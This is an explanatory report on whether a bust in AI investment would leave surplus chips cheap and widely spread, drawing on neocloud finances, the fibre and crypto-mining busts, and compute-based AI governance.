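# Stranded AI chips: what cheap computing power after an investment bust would spread, and to whom

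## What a glut of AI computing power would be, and the claims made about it

A glut of AI computing power occurs when owners offer more working AI chips than users will rent at a price that repays the chips' cost. The prospect worries investors because the industry has bought so many chips on credit. Mihir Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* reports that eight large companies planned to invest over $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the industry was adding about $100 billion of debt a quarter that autumn. If the investment fails to pay off, the chips might come onto the market cheaply, as surplus optical fibre did after 2001. The effects would depend on who got the chips, what they could do with them, and how far existing rules assume that computing power is scarce.

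As of early December 2026, a glut of AI computing power is possible but has not happened. Some companies that borrowed to buy chips are under financial strain, but renting a chip costs more than it did a year ago.

### Chips, GPU-hours and what they are for

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks use. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Cloud companies rent out chips by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). Renting eight H100s for a day uses 192 GPU-hours, which costs $480 at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

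A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers count FLOP to measure how much computing went into a model. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so one GPU-hour on an H100 yields at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Real jobs get less because chips spend part of the hour waiting for data and for one another.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing power that works as a single system. The fast links inside it are its interconnect. When many chips train one model together, each does part of the work and must exchange results with the others at every step, so slow links leave chips waiting. A thousand H100s supply the same number of GPU-hours whether they share a fast network in one hall or are spread across a hundred basements,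 but only the ones in the hall are much use for a job that all the chips must do together.

Developers use computing power in three ways. Pretraining builds a model from raw data, often using thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model and usually takes far less computing power. Inference is running the model to get answers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, though serving millions of users takes thousands, and they cite company estimates that 80 to 90% of AI computing goes on inference. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, lets its user skip pretraining.

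### Falling shares, failing owners and surplus chips

Talk of an "AI bubble" conflates three events that can happen separately: AI companies' shares fall, chip owners go broke, and there are more chips than anyone will pay to use.

Share prices can fall without any change in the number of chips in data centres. Cory Doctorow recalls in Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's efficient model wiped $589 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day. But a fall in share prices can affect chip owners later. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of gains outside their ordinary business in the first quarter of 2026, much of it on paper, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Such gains would become losses if the companies in which the three hold stakes fell in value.

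Owners of AI chips can fail even when there is no surplus of computing power. Suppose a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, buys 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each, roughly the price Kshirsagar gives, and borrows the full $30 million for two years at 15% interest. Customers rent every chip for every hour at $2.50, close to contract prices in 2026, and pay $21.9 million a year. Running the chips costs $0.40 per GPU-hour, or $3.5 million a year, and interest costs another $4.5 million. After two years the company has saved $27.8 million and owes $30 million. If no lender will renew the loan, it defaults even though every chip is rented. (The example leaves out the costs of the building and the network, which would increase the shortfall.) The lenders sell the chips for, say, $20 million to another company, which keeps renting them to the same customers at $2.50. Supply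 and demand haven't changed, so there is no reason for the rental price to fall.

Suppose instead that customers want only 600 of the 1,000 chips at $2.50. The owner cuts the price to fill the rest, and so do its competitors. At $1.00, with every chip busy again, the company earns $8.8 million a year, which covers running costs and interest and leaves under $1 million towards the $30 million it owes. Its chips are stranded, since it can't recover what they cost. It keeps them on because $1.00 is still above the running-cost floor of about $0.40, the price below which it would lose less by switching them off. In this example, $2.50 stands for the market of 2026, $1.00 for a glut, and $0.40 for the bottom of a glut.

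In autumn 2026, the market looked more like the case of a neocloud that defaults while all its chips are rented. Yields on some debt of CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, had reached 15%, while H100 rents were 45% higher than the previous December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry*. Idle chips don't prove there is a glut either. That October, Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses, reportedly because it lacked the power and buildings to run them, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech's Big Plans*.

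### The argument in five links

The claim that a bust would spread AI capabilities, for good or ill, needs five things to happen in turn.

1. Owners overbuild. Demand that keeps growing would break this link, and so would a shortage of electricity, since a chip nobody can plug in adds nothing to supply. Projects that never leave the drawing board don't add chips either: the analysts Sightline Climate, whom Bad Habitus' *The AI Stranded Asset Problem* cites, thought 30 to 50% of the American data-centre capacity announced for 2026 unlikely to open that year.
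2. Chips become cheap. An owner with an installed chip spends little to rent it for one more hour, so competition can push the price a long way down. It won't if rich owners keep spare chips for their own work, or if they scrap old chips that earn less than their electricity costs.
3. The cheap chips reach new hands, by sale or by rental. This fails if the only buyers with the power, cooling and staff to run them are the cloud companies that own most of them already.
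4. The new holders can do something they could not do before. They can't if the chips come in small lots without a fast interconnect and the job is pretraining. Nor does cheapness add much where the job was cheap all along, as with running a small open-weight model.
5. Rules that rely on scarcity weaken. Most of their force survives if the chips stay in the same large buildings under owners known to the authorities, or if the rules apply to what a model can do, whatever computing went into it.

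A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems when read link by link. If each of the five links has a 60% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about an 8% chance. But a link can also hold partly. A modest fall in rents would give some people somewhat more computing power, which may be enough for certain uses.

### Four positions

Doctorow thinks cheap computing power will spread AI. He expects a crash to leave behind unemployed engineers, open models and "cheap GPUs bought out of bankruptcy for pennies on the dollar", much as the dot-com crash left San Francisco with empty offices and idle servers for the next wave of companies. Others fear this spread because computing would also become cheaper for malicious users. Sastry and colleagues note that the first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had plenty of computing power or large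 grants from those who did, which suggests that the cost of chips was holding others back. But Doctorow also claims that GPUs wear out in two to three years, or in 54 days under heavy use, and if he is right, few of the chips sold in bankruptcy would be worth buying.

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, draws the opposite conclusion from the chips' short life. He argues that a bust would leave the market at least as concentrated as before. Bankrupt telecoms companies left fibre that its buyers could use for decades. But AI chips, he says, last only one to three years before they wear out or better chips supersede them, so a newcomer with three-year-old chips cannot compete with giants running the latest ones. He later added in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that sellers and buyers of used chips are "substantially the same people". The research firm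 Gartner expects 80% of independent neoclouds to close by 2030.

How long a chip stays useful matters most here, and the evidence is poor. Kshirsagar's estimate of physical wear rests on one unnamed Google architect. Bryant (2025), in *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears*, allows perhaps five years. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, but she has a commercial interest in saying so. In December 2025, with the H100 renting at about $2.10, Kshirsagar expected that once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived in quantity, data centres short of power would find H100s not worth running at any price. Rents then rose for most of a year. Chamath Palihapitiya, founder of the investment firm Social Capital, attributes the rise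 to the same shortage of power, which keeps new chips from going into service and leaves the old ones in demand. Kshirsagar could still be right about a glut, when power might be plentiful, but the rise shows that an old chip's value depends on how many new ones are running. His point about buyers is also weaker for renters, who need no building or cooling of their own.

A third camp doubts that a glut will come. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the world's computing infrastructure severely under-built, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, and Contrary Research repeats brokers' anecdotes of fifty buyers for every seller. Brockman's claim is weak evidence because his company needs investors to keep paying for data centres, but a year of rising rents is better evidence. The hedge-fund founder Ken Griffin and Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before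 2008, disagree with this camp. Griffin warns of a "freefall" in prices once supply passes demand. The case against a glut weakened somewhat in late November 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

The last position is that a glut may well come but would hardly matter, because better algorithms and open weights already spread AI faster than cheap chips could. Much of the case for it comes from Sastry and colleagues, though they reach a different conclusion. They write that better algorithms raise a model's abilities without extra computing power, and that once developers release a model, others can often compress it to run on less powerful hardware. Doctorow also expects large gains from tuning existing open models. But the effects of better algorithms and cheap chips are hard to separate. Efficient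 models may themselves strand the data centres, as Bad Habitus suggests, and researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so cheap computing power could speed up algorithmic progress. The position is strongest for inference and fine-tuning, and weakest for pretraining a large model from scratch.

### Why governments regulate AI through its chips

The fifth link matters because much AI policy works through hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a rule that lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues gave the first full statement of the reasoning behind such measures, though they credit a 2018 work by Tim Hwang as a forerunner. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control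 because they are files, and anyone with a copy can make another. A model can also run on so few chips that no regulator could find every copy in use. Pretraining a leading model, however, takes a great deal of equipment in one place, and they name four properties that make this equipment governable.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable because they use a lot of electricity and need buildings, permits and a grid connection. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. But an owner could hide a site underground or inside a factory, and even when a data centre is visible, outsiders can't see what its customers are computing. Sastry and colleagues also warn that detection would be harder if it became practical to spread training across many sites.

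Computing power is excludable, meaning that its holder can refuse it to others. Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who can cut them off. Published algorithms can't be controlled this way. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Computing power is also easier to measure than a research team's talent, because officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Its supply is concentrated in a few companies. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines TSMC depends on. A government that can influence those companies can influence who gets new chips.

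A glut would weaken some of these properties but not others. Chips would be as easy to count as before. However, the small number of manufacturers gives control only over the first sale, and a bankrupt neocloud's chips have already been sold once. Exclusion relies on owners who are willing to turn customers away, and a company that cannot meet its interest payments would be less willing to do so. Detection depends on whether the chips stay together. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules, partly to protect privacy, so chips that a bust scattered in small lots would fall outside the rules even if every owner obeyed the law.

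## What became of surplus fibre and mining machines after earlier busts

The surplus from the 2022 slump in cryptocurrency mining is a closer match for stranded AI chips than surplus optical fibre, where most comparisons between AI and earlier bubbles start. American telecoms companies laid far more fibre in the late 1990s than their customers could use. The mining surplus consisted of chips that their owners could ship, and some were the same kind of graphics processor that runs AI models.

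### What the telecoms companies borrowed and built

Congress opened American telecoms to new competitors in 1996. Over the next five years companies invested more than $500 billion in fibre, switches and wireless networks, mostly with borrowed money (Quartz, 2026). *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005) puts the fibre portion at some $90 billion. Suppliers also lent money, and Lucent, the largest North American maker of telecoms equipment, committed $8.1 billion in loans to its customers (Tunguz, 2025, *Circular Financing*). By July 2002 the industry owed nearly $1 trillion on some estimates, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, told the Senate (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*).

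The fibre builders expected internet traffic to double every 100 days. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen from September 2002, traces the claim to WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNet routinely counted the capacity of its fibre as traffic. Two government agencies repeated the claim with WorldCom as their only source. Traffic probably grew about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought in the general public. After that, it roughly doubled each year, according to Andrew Odlyzko, one of the first researchers to question the claim. Over four years, traffic grows about 25,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days and 16-fold if it doubles every year.

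### Where the 2.7% figure comes from

Channel Futures (2001) reported a study of 22 American routes on which carriers had lit 22% of the fibre strands, meaning they had fitted the electronics that send light through them. Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* gives about 25% for the national backbone, and the bank Merrill Lynch estimated 35%. Accounts of the bust often say that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. That number comes from Dreazen, who credits the research firm TeleGeography and applies it to "the installed fiber". Read literally, it means that about 97% of strands were dark, which doesn't fit the other counts.

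TeleGeography was most likely measuring potential capacity. A strand can carry many channels, each a different colour of light, and a carrier switches them on as it needs them. If a cable has 100 strands, and its owner has lit 25 of them and switched on 8 of the 80 possible channels in each, a quarter of the strands are in use but only 2.5% of the cable's potential capacity. TeleGeography's other figures from those years also measure potential capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites TeleGeography's estimates that carriers had lit 1.3% of the potential capacity into Chicago and 1.8% of Europe's. Karnaugh's *How far behind are we?*, a web forum post, reproduces a later update that gives 3% for routes between cities in Europe and the United States.

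A different 3% figure came from Merrill Lynch, which estimated in March 2001 that traffic filled, on average, 3% of the capacity carriers had in service. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) describes how readers took this to mean that 97% of the network lay idle, although carriers must build for peak hours and historically used about 15% of capacity on average.

Low figures like these overstate the waste. Trenches and rights of way cost far more than fibre, so a sensible company buries plenty of spare strands while the trench is open. An AI chip in a warehouse is a worse sign, because most of the spending went on the chip.

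Companies that sold fibre went further and denied there was a glut. OFS Fitel, a cable maker, took Merrill Lynch's revised figure for average use in 2002, 10.7%, and multiplied it by ten to allow for peaks. Carriers would then need 107% of the capacity they had, so it predicted a shortage by the winter. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would put peak use at 54 to 64%. Fordahl (2002), in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame*, also found analysts who believed that most long-haul routes were filling up. The shortage didn't come, and three years later Young reported that about 85% of American fibre was still dark and less than 5% of total capacity was in use, about the same as in 2001.

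### Prices, bankruptcies and the long wait

Around 2000, leasing a 155-megabit circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year. By early 2002 the price had fallen more than 90%, to less than $150,000, according to Mark (2002) in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*. By then sellers were charging at or below cost, and prices stopped falling. That October, Lightwave's *Long-haul bandwidth prices stabilising on key routes* (2002) reported that New York to London prices had risen slightly every month since April.

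Rents for AI chips could not fall 92% and stay there, because that would take an H100 from $2.50 an hour to $0.20, half of what it costs to run.

Communications of the ACM counts more than 60 telecoms bankruptcies by 2002. Bond investors across the sector recovered just over 20% of their money, Quartz reports. But Powell told senators that 23 wireline and fixed-wireless companies had gone into bankruptcy since November 2001 with only the most minor interruptions to service. A bankrupt carrier kept its network running and came out with less debt, so it could charge less than a rival that still had to repay its lenders. Dreazen warned that this might set off a second wave of failures, and Young attributes part of the glut's persistence to the survival of companies like Global Crossing. A failed neocloud's chips would likewise stay on the market, under a new owner who could charge less.

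The fibre surplus lasted about a decade, and an H100 left unused for that long would be scrap. If 2.7% of potential capacity was in use in 2002 and traffic doubled every year, traffic should have filled the rest in a little over five years. But potential capacity kept growing, because better electronics sent more channels down the same strands. Cablefax reports that capacity needs in Europe and the United States grew by more than 50% a year after 2002, and that nearly 90% of American operators in a TeleGeography survey planned to light more channels in 2010. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) credits video streaming in the early 2010s with absorbing much of the excess. American companies laid more fibre in 2011 than in any year since 2000.

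### Global Crossing

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a network that linked 27 countries. When it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, its books showed assets of $22.4 billion and debts of $12.4 billion. Two Asian companies had offered $750 million for 79% of it: Hutchison Whampoa, the Hong Kong conglomerate of the billionaire Li Ka-shing, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, which belonged to the Singaporean state. By August they had cut the offer to $250 million for 61.5%. That valued all the shares at about $407 million, under 2% of the assets' book value. (The comparison is rough, since the new company also carried some debt and the old book value was inflated.)

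The deal then needed clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks. American government traffic ran over the network, and officials worried about Hutchison's ties to Beijing. Hutchison offered to take a passive role, but the review dragged on, and the company withdrew at the end of April 2003. Its Singaporean partner took over its share and won approval that September, after accepting security conditions on how it would run the American network. Global Crossing left bankruptcy in December 2003.

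The process took almost two years, which mattered little because engineers had designed the cables to last 25 or 30. The same delay could use up a third or more of an AI chip's useful life. The security review would also be harder to repeat. CFIUS had one company and two named buyers to examine, and the cables would stay in place. A lender who sells servers by the pallet has many buyers and can fly the goods out the next day, so the burden would fall mostly on export licences.

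### Who ended up with the fibre

Carriers that survived the bust did best. Level 3, a fibre company whose shares had lost over 95% of their value, raised $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. It bought Genuity, an internet carrier, and took its network out of use. Other carriers hoped buyers would do this, because each closure reduced the glut. In 2011 Level 3 bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including debt. CenturyLink, an older telephone company, bought Level 3 in 2017.

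Some fibre reached new owners. By 2005 a buyer could get dark (unlit) strands for as little as $35 a mile, though $350 to $400 was more usual. Four Midwestern universities planned to buy their own link to Chicago, at $2.5 million to $5 million each over five years, to run network experiments that a rented line would not allow. Corbato and Cotter (2005) describe American research institutions as "aggressively pursuing" dark fibre after the downturn. Banks and trading firms also showed more interest. In 2005 Google advertised for someone to negotiate dark-fibre contracts, and by the late 2010s the big web companies were using more international capacity than the carriers.

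Young explains that few organisations moved enough data to justify the cost of using their own fibre, which kept more newcomers from buying it. Equipping a line from New York to Los Angeles cost millions of dollars, and running it cost another $45,000 to $50,000 a month. Most young companies gained as customers, as a video site could in 2005 by using cheap bandwidth without owning any fibre.

This weakens Kshirsagar's contrast between lasting fibre and short-lived chips, since most of the fibre did not reach newcomers despite its long life. The cost of putting it into service kept most of them out, and anyone who buys a rack of used H100s without a suitable building faces a similar cost.

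### Graphics cards after Ethereum

Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by running calculations that secure the currency's network. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do only one kind of calculation. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a method that suited ordinary GPUs, so miners bought millions of them and helped cause the 2021 shortage. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and miners lost their main source of income from those GPUs.

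Some miners switched to smaller coins, but so many did so at once that most earned less than they spent on electricity. Others sold their cards, many of them to gamers. A used RTX 3080, a popular Nvidia gaming card, had sold for well over $1,000 during the shortage and went for about half that by the autumn. The cards could also do some AI work, and Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that runs on a gaming card, had come out only weeks before. How many ex-mining cards ended up running it is unknown. The cards were no use for training large models, because mining needs almost no communication between cards and miners had often given each one only a single slow connection.

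The miners who did best out of AI bought new chips. CoreWeave started as an Ethereum miner with fewer than two dozen employees. It moved into cloud computing in 2019, three years before Ethereum mining ended, and grew by buying Nvidia's data-centre chips on credit. Its experience of running GPUs in bulk mattered more than its old mining cards.

### Core Scientific and the machines that went abroad

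Core Scientific, one of the largest American Bitcoin miners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after the price of Bitcoin fell and electricity became more expensive. Like many miners, it had borrowed against its machines. In early 2023 it agreed to hand more than 27,000 of them to NYDIG, a lender to the industry, to settle $38.6 million of debt. That is about $1,400 a machine, when comparable ones had sold for several times as much in late 2021. The figure comes from a settlement, so it is only a rough guide to market value.

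Bitcoin's price had more than doubled by the time Core Scientific left bankruptcy in January 2024. That June, CoreWeave signed twelve-year contracts to put its AI servers in Core Scientific's buildings, and by early 2025 the two companies expected the contracts to bring in about $10 billion in revenue. CoreWeave then tried to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October 2025. The sites needed expensive conversion because AI servers need better cooling, back-up power and networking than mining machines do. But they already had large grid connections, at a time when getting a new one could take years. Bitcoin machines cannot run AI models, so the machines Core Scientific had given up were not used for this work.

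Used mining machines are easy to move between countries. When China cracked down on mining in mid-2021, its share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from 44% to zero in two months, according to researchers at the University of Cambridge. Some of the machines went to Kazakhstan and the United States. In the Cambridge figures for early 2022, China was back at about a fifth, presumably because miners who had hidden from the authorities were appearing in the data again. Machines later left the United States too. Ethan Vera of Luxor, a mining-services company, estimated in 2024 that owners would move about 600,000 older machines abroad, mostly to Africa and South America, as Bitcoin's payments to miners halved.

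Old mining machines move abroad to places with cheap electricity. A common model, the Antminer S19, uses about 78 kilowatt-hours a day. If it earns $5 a day, it loses money where power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and makes $1.10 a day where power costs 5 cents. Owners of AI chips have less reason to move them, because electricity is a much smaller share of what the chips earn. An H100 uses perhaps $0.10 to $0.15 of power an hour, which is trivial when the chip rents for $2.50 an hour but starts to matter when the rent is near $0.40.

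### Which parts of the fibre comparison hold

| | Fibre | Mining machines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life | 25 to 30 years by design, per Hardy | Roughly 3 to 5 years, longer where power is cheap | Disputed: estimates run from 1 to 3 years up to 6 or more |
| Running cost | Little while dark; $45,000 to $50,000 a month for a lit New York to Los Angeles line, per Young | High: electricity takes most of the income when margins are thin | About $0.40 per GPU-hour for an H100, 16% of a $2.50 rent |
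| Share of value in the short-lived part | Low: trenches and rights of way cost most, and carriers add electronics in stages | High: most of the outlay goes on machines | High: chips, servers and networking make up roughly 60% or more of a new AI data centre's cost |
| Ease of moving | None | Easy: machines ship in boxes and need only power and an internet connection | Single servers move easily; a cluster needs its network rebuilt |
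| Specialist staff | Needed to light and maintain a line | Few | Few for one server, many for a large cluster |
| Legal limits on sale | Regulators must approve transfers; CFIUS can review foreign buyers | Few | Few inside the United States; exports to China and some other countries need a licence |

The financial side of the fibre bust is a good guide to what could happen with AI chips. Lenders can lose most of their money while the equipment keeps running, and users can benefit greatly from low prices without owning any of it. Credit risk varies more among AI companies, however. Quartz points out that the largest AI spenders entered the boom with strong cash flows, unlike the telecoms companies, so the fibre comparison fits the neoclouds and perhaps Oracle better than it fits Microsoft or Alphabet.

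Surplus AI chips would not stay useful for as long as surplus fibre did. Fibre could lie unused until demand arrived, and new electronics at each end made the old strands more useful, but an AI chip is the part that newer electronics replace. Owners of cheap chips would therefore have to find users within a few years, as owners of mining machines did, and could move the chips across borders to do so.

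The site is the part of an AI data centre most like fibre, because land and a grid connection outlast several generations of chips, as Core Scientific's creditors found. Buildings stay useful for longer than chips but not as long as the site. A hall built for Nvidia's H100 chips uses air to cool racks that draw around 40 kilowatts each, while Nvidia's later systems draw 120 kilowatts or more per rack and need liquid cooling. Whoever buys a failed data centre in 2030 may have to replace the cooling as well as the chips, but will still have a power connection that a competitor would wait years to get.

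## How a surplus of AI chips could arise, and the state of the market in late 2026

AI chips can become surplus when users want less computing than companies have built, when newer chips or more efficient methods undercut older chips, or when new rules, a lack of power or a halt in training prevent owners from using their chips as planned. Lenders may also stop funding chip owners. This cause gets the most attention, but on its own it ruins owners without leaving their chips idle. By early December 2026 the credit trouble was severe. Chip rents had risen for most of the year and fallen slightly in November, and some owners in Southeast Asia had chips but no customers they could legally serve.

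### How each cause would move rents

If lenders stop funding chip owners while customers still want the chips, new orders stop and rents should hold or rise. Something similar happened in early 2026 without a credit crisis. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, memory prices soared and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made existing chips scarcer. Rents may not hold, however, if the customers lose their funding too. The report lists fundraising by OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller AI labs among the reasons chips ran short, so a panic that also cut off the labs' money would reduce demand for chips.

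If companies build more chips than users want at current rents, rents fall until someone takes the spare chips. How far they fall depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use grows when the price drops by 1%. With an elasticity of 1, H100 rents would fall from $2.50 to $1.00 if there were 2.5 times as many chips as users want at $2.50. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 1.6 times as many would be enough, and with 0.25, only about 1.26 times. SemiAnalysis describes demand as "relatively inelastic (for now)" and concludes that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Inelastic demand also means that a modest surplus could lower rents a long way.

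The rent on newer chips limits the rent on old ones. If a new chip does three times the work of an H100, nobody should pay more for an H100 than a third of the new chip's rent. (Three is only an illustration, since the true ratio varies with the job.) The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report, cites measurements by the start-up Liquid Compute that show rent for the B300, a Blackwell chip, rising from $4.55 in November 2025 to $7.19 a year later. At three to one, the most an H100 could rent for rose from about $1.50 to $2.40. H100 contract prices followed roughly the same path, which suggests that old chips held their value because new ones were scarce. At the same ratio, a B300 at $3.00 would lower the H100's rent to $1.00 even if demand for AI were still growing.

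More efficient methods cut the GPU-hours each task needs, but cheaper tasks also attract more use. AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and in autumn 2026 token prices fell as cheap open models spread and OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other. Usage soared, but customers' spending slowed sharply, according to Axios reporting relayed by the Greek business paper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026). Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, told Axios that the firms most committed to AI were slowing their spending fastest. Chip owners need that spending to recover the cost of their chips, so even heavily used chips can end up stranded.

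When chips lose their intended use, the market splits. If a rule bars one group of customers, owners offer their chips to others, whose rents fall, while the barred customers pay more for whatever chips they can still get. Chips without power, like the ones in Amazon's warehouses, instead help keep rents up, and they will be older when their owners plug them in. A halt to the largest training runs would free the biggest and best-connected clusters. Their owners could use them for inference, taking work from smaller clusters and lowering rents for everyone.

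### CoreWeave and its lenders

CoreWeave, the largest independent neocloud, is the main test of whether lenders will keep funding chip owners. It owed $35.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and about $47 billion three months later. ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and a net loss of $709 million. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports interest of $846 million and operating income of $207 million. These figures somewhat overstate the immediate danger, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation on the chips, which takes no cash. The larger problem is that CoreWeave must keep buying chips to deliver what it has sold. In the first nine months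 of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on equipment and buildings and took in $5.6 billion from operations, so it needed about $18 billion in outside funding.

Lenders now charge much more for that money. CoreWeave's 9.75% bonds, which mature in October 2031, fell to 74 cents on the dollar on 25 November, a yield of 17.9% if the company repays in full. They recovered to 79 cents by 1 December, a yield of 16.2%, before dropping again. *KI-Schulden* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck.de, puts the premium on credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, at 13.1% a year for CoreWeave on 25 November and 3.6% for Oracle. It puts the implied chance of a CoreWeave default within five years at 68%.

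The 68% comes from a formula that assumes, as traders usually do, that bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default. The yearly chance of default is then the premium divided by the 60 cents they would lose, or about 22%, which compounds to roughly two-thirds over five years. If bondholders recovered only 20 cents, as in the telecoms bust, the same premium would imply just under 60%. The figure also includes whatever extra the sellers of insurance charge for taking the risk, and the market is so thin that a few trades can move it. Bettors on the prediction site Polymarket put the chance of a CoreWeave bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%, according to Protos. Credit Benchmark, a company that pools banks' own risk estimates, gave neoclouds as a group a 4.8% chance of default within a year, according to Patrick Kulp in IT Brew. A default looks quite possible, but none of these figures is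 precise enough to plan around.

CoreWeave has contracts to set against its debt. Meta has committed $35 billion through 2032 and OpenAI about $22 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, and Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. The Meta and OpenAI commitments total about $57 billion, more than the debt, but CoreWeave must pay for electricity, staff and chips it has yet to buy before any of that revenue reaches lenders. OpenAI's commitment also depends on its ability to pay. The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, some 20% below its internal target for the quarter, and CoreWeave's shares fell almost 8%.

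Lenders seem to be judging CoreWeave's customers as much as its chips. That same week they competed to fund a six-year, $4.35 billion loan to CoreWeave at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, also on aktiencheck.de. The loan is secured by the GPUs that serve Meta's contract, and orders for it passed $10 billion. Unsecured lenders, by contrast, wanted 16 to 18%. CoreWeave told investors that it would not issue more unsecured bonds at such yields. It plans to rely on similar secured loans, its own cash flow and its customers, from whom it expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. Customers who pay in advance probably do not expect rents to collapse soon.

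The loan also qualifies a warning from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with neoclouds by renting out chips. According to Mint, he wrote in October that more than 200 neoclouds faced "guppy-level death" and that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Smaller companies did struggle to raise money. The Australian neocloud Firmus abandoned its stock-market listing, and the Korean one, Elice, lost more than 30% of its value after its shares began trading, according to The Daily Upside. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) notes that the British neocloud Nscale increased its debt from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months and said it needed more cash.

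Mark McDonald, an analyst at Gartner, told Kulp that whoever took over a failed neocloud's chips would probably reprice them. He didn't say whether prices would rise or fall, and a customer who loses a cheap old contract in late 2026 might well pay more.

### How much computing users will want

Gartner estimates that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% return on the capital invested, but it expects businesses and consumers to pay no more than $3.6 trillion. It concludes that more than 80% of neoclouds will cease to be independent, a figure that includes those bought by richer companies. It also thinks that over $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could lose value on its owners' books.

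The $4.9 trillion gap doesn't measure idle chips. Part of it is the 12% profit that investors would hope for, and an owner who earns 4% would be disappointed but would keep the chips running. The gap also includes spending that companies have announced but not yet made. If they believe the forecast, they will cancel some of that spending, and the chips they don't buy can't become surplus. The gap matters more for chips already installed. If Gartner is right about revenue, many of those would be stranded, though still working.

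Chamath Palihapitiya expects the industry to have more computing capacity than businesses need in 2027. He thinks some of it will earn less than its cost of capital and some will stand unused, according to Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall*. He also thinks scarce power kept old chips in demand in 2026, which implies that this effect could end. SemiAnalysis forecasts that data centres outside China will add 51 gigawatts in 2027, about double the 2026 addition, with three-quarters of the projects already under construction, according to The Daily Upside. It estimates that 50 megawatts can support about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so 51 gigawatts could support about 24 million if all of it went to such chips. Some of the projects will finish late, as earlier ones have.

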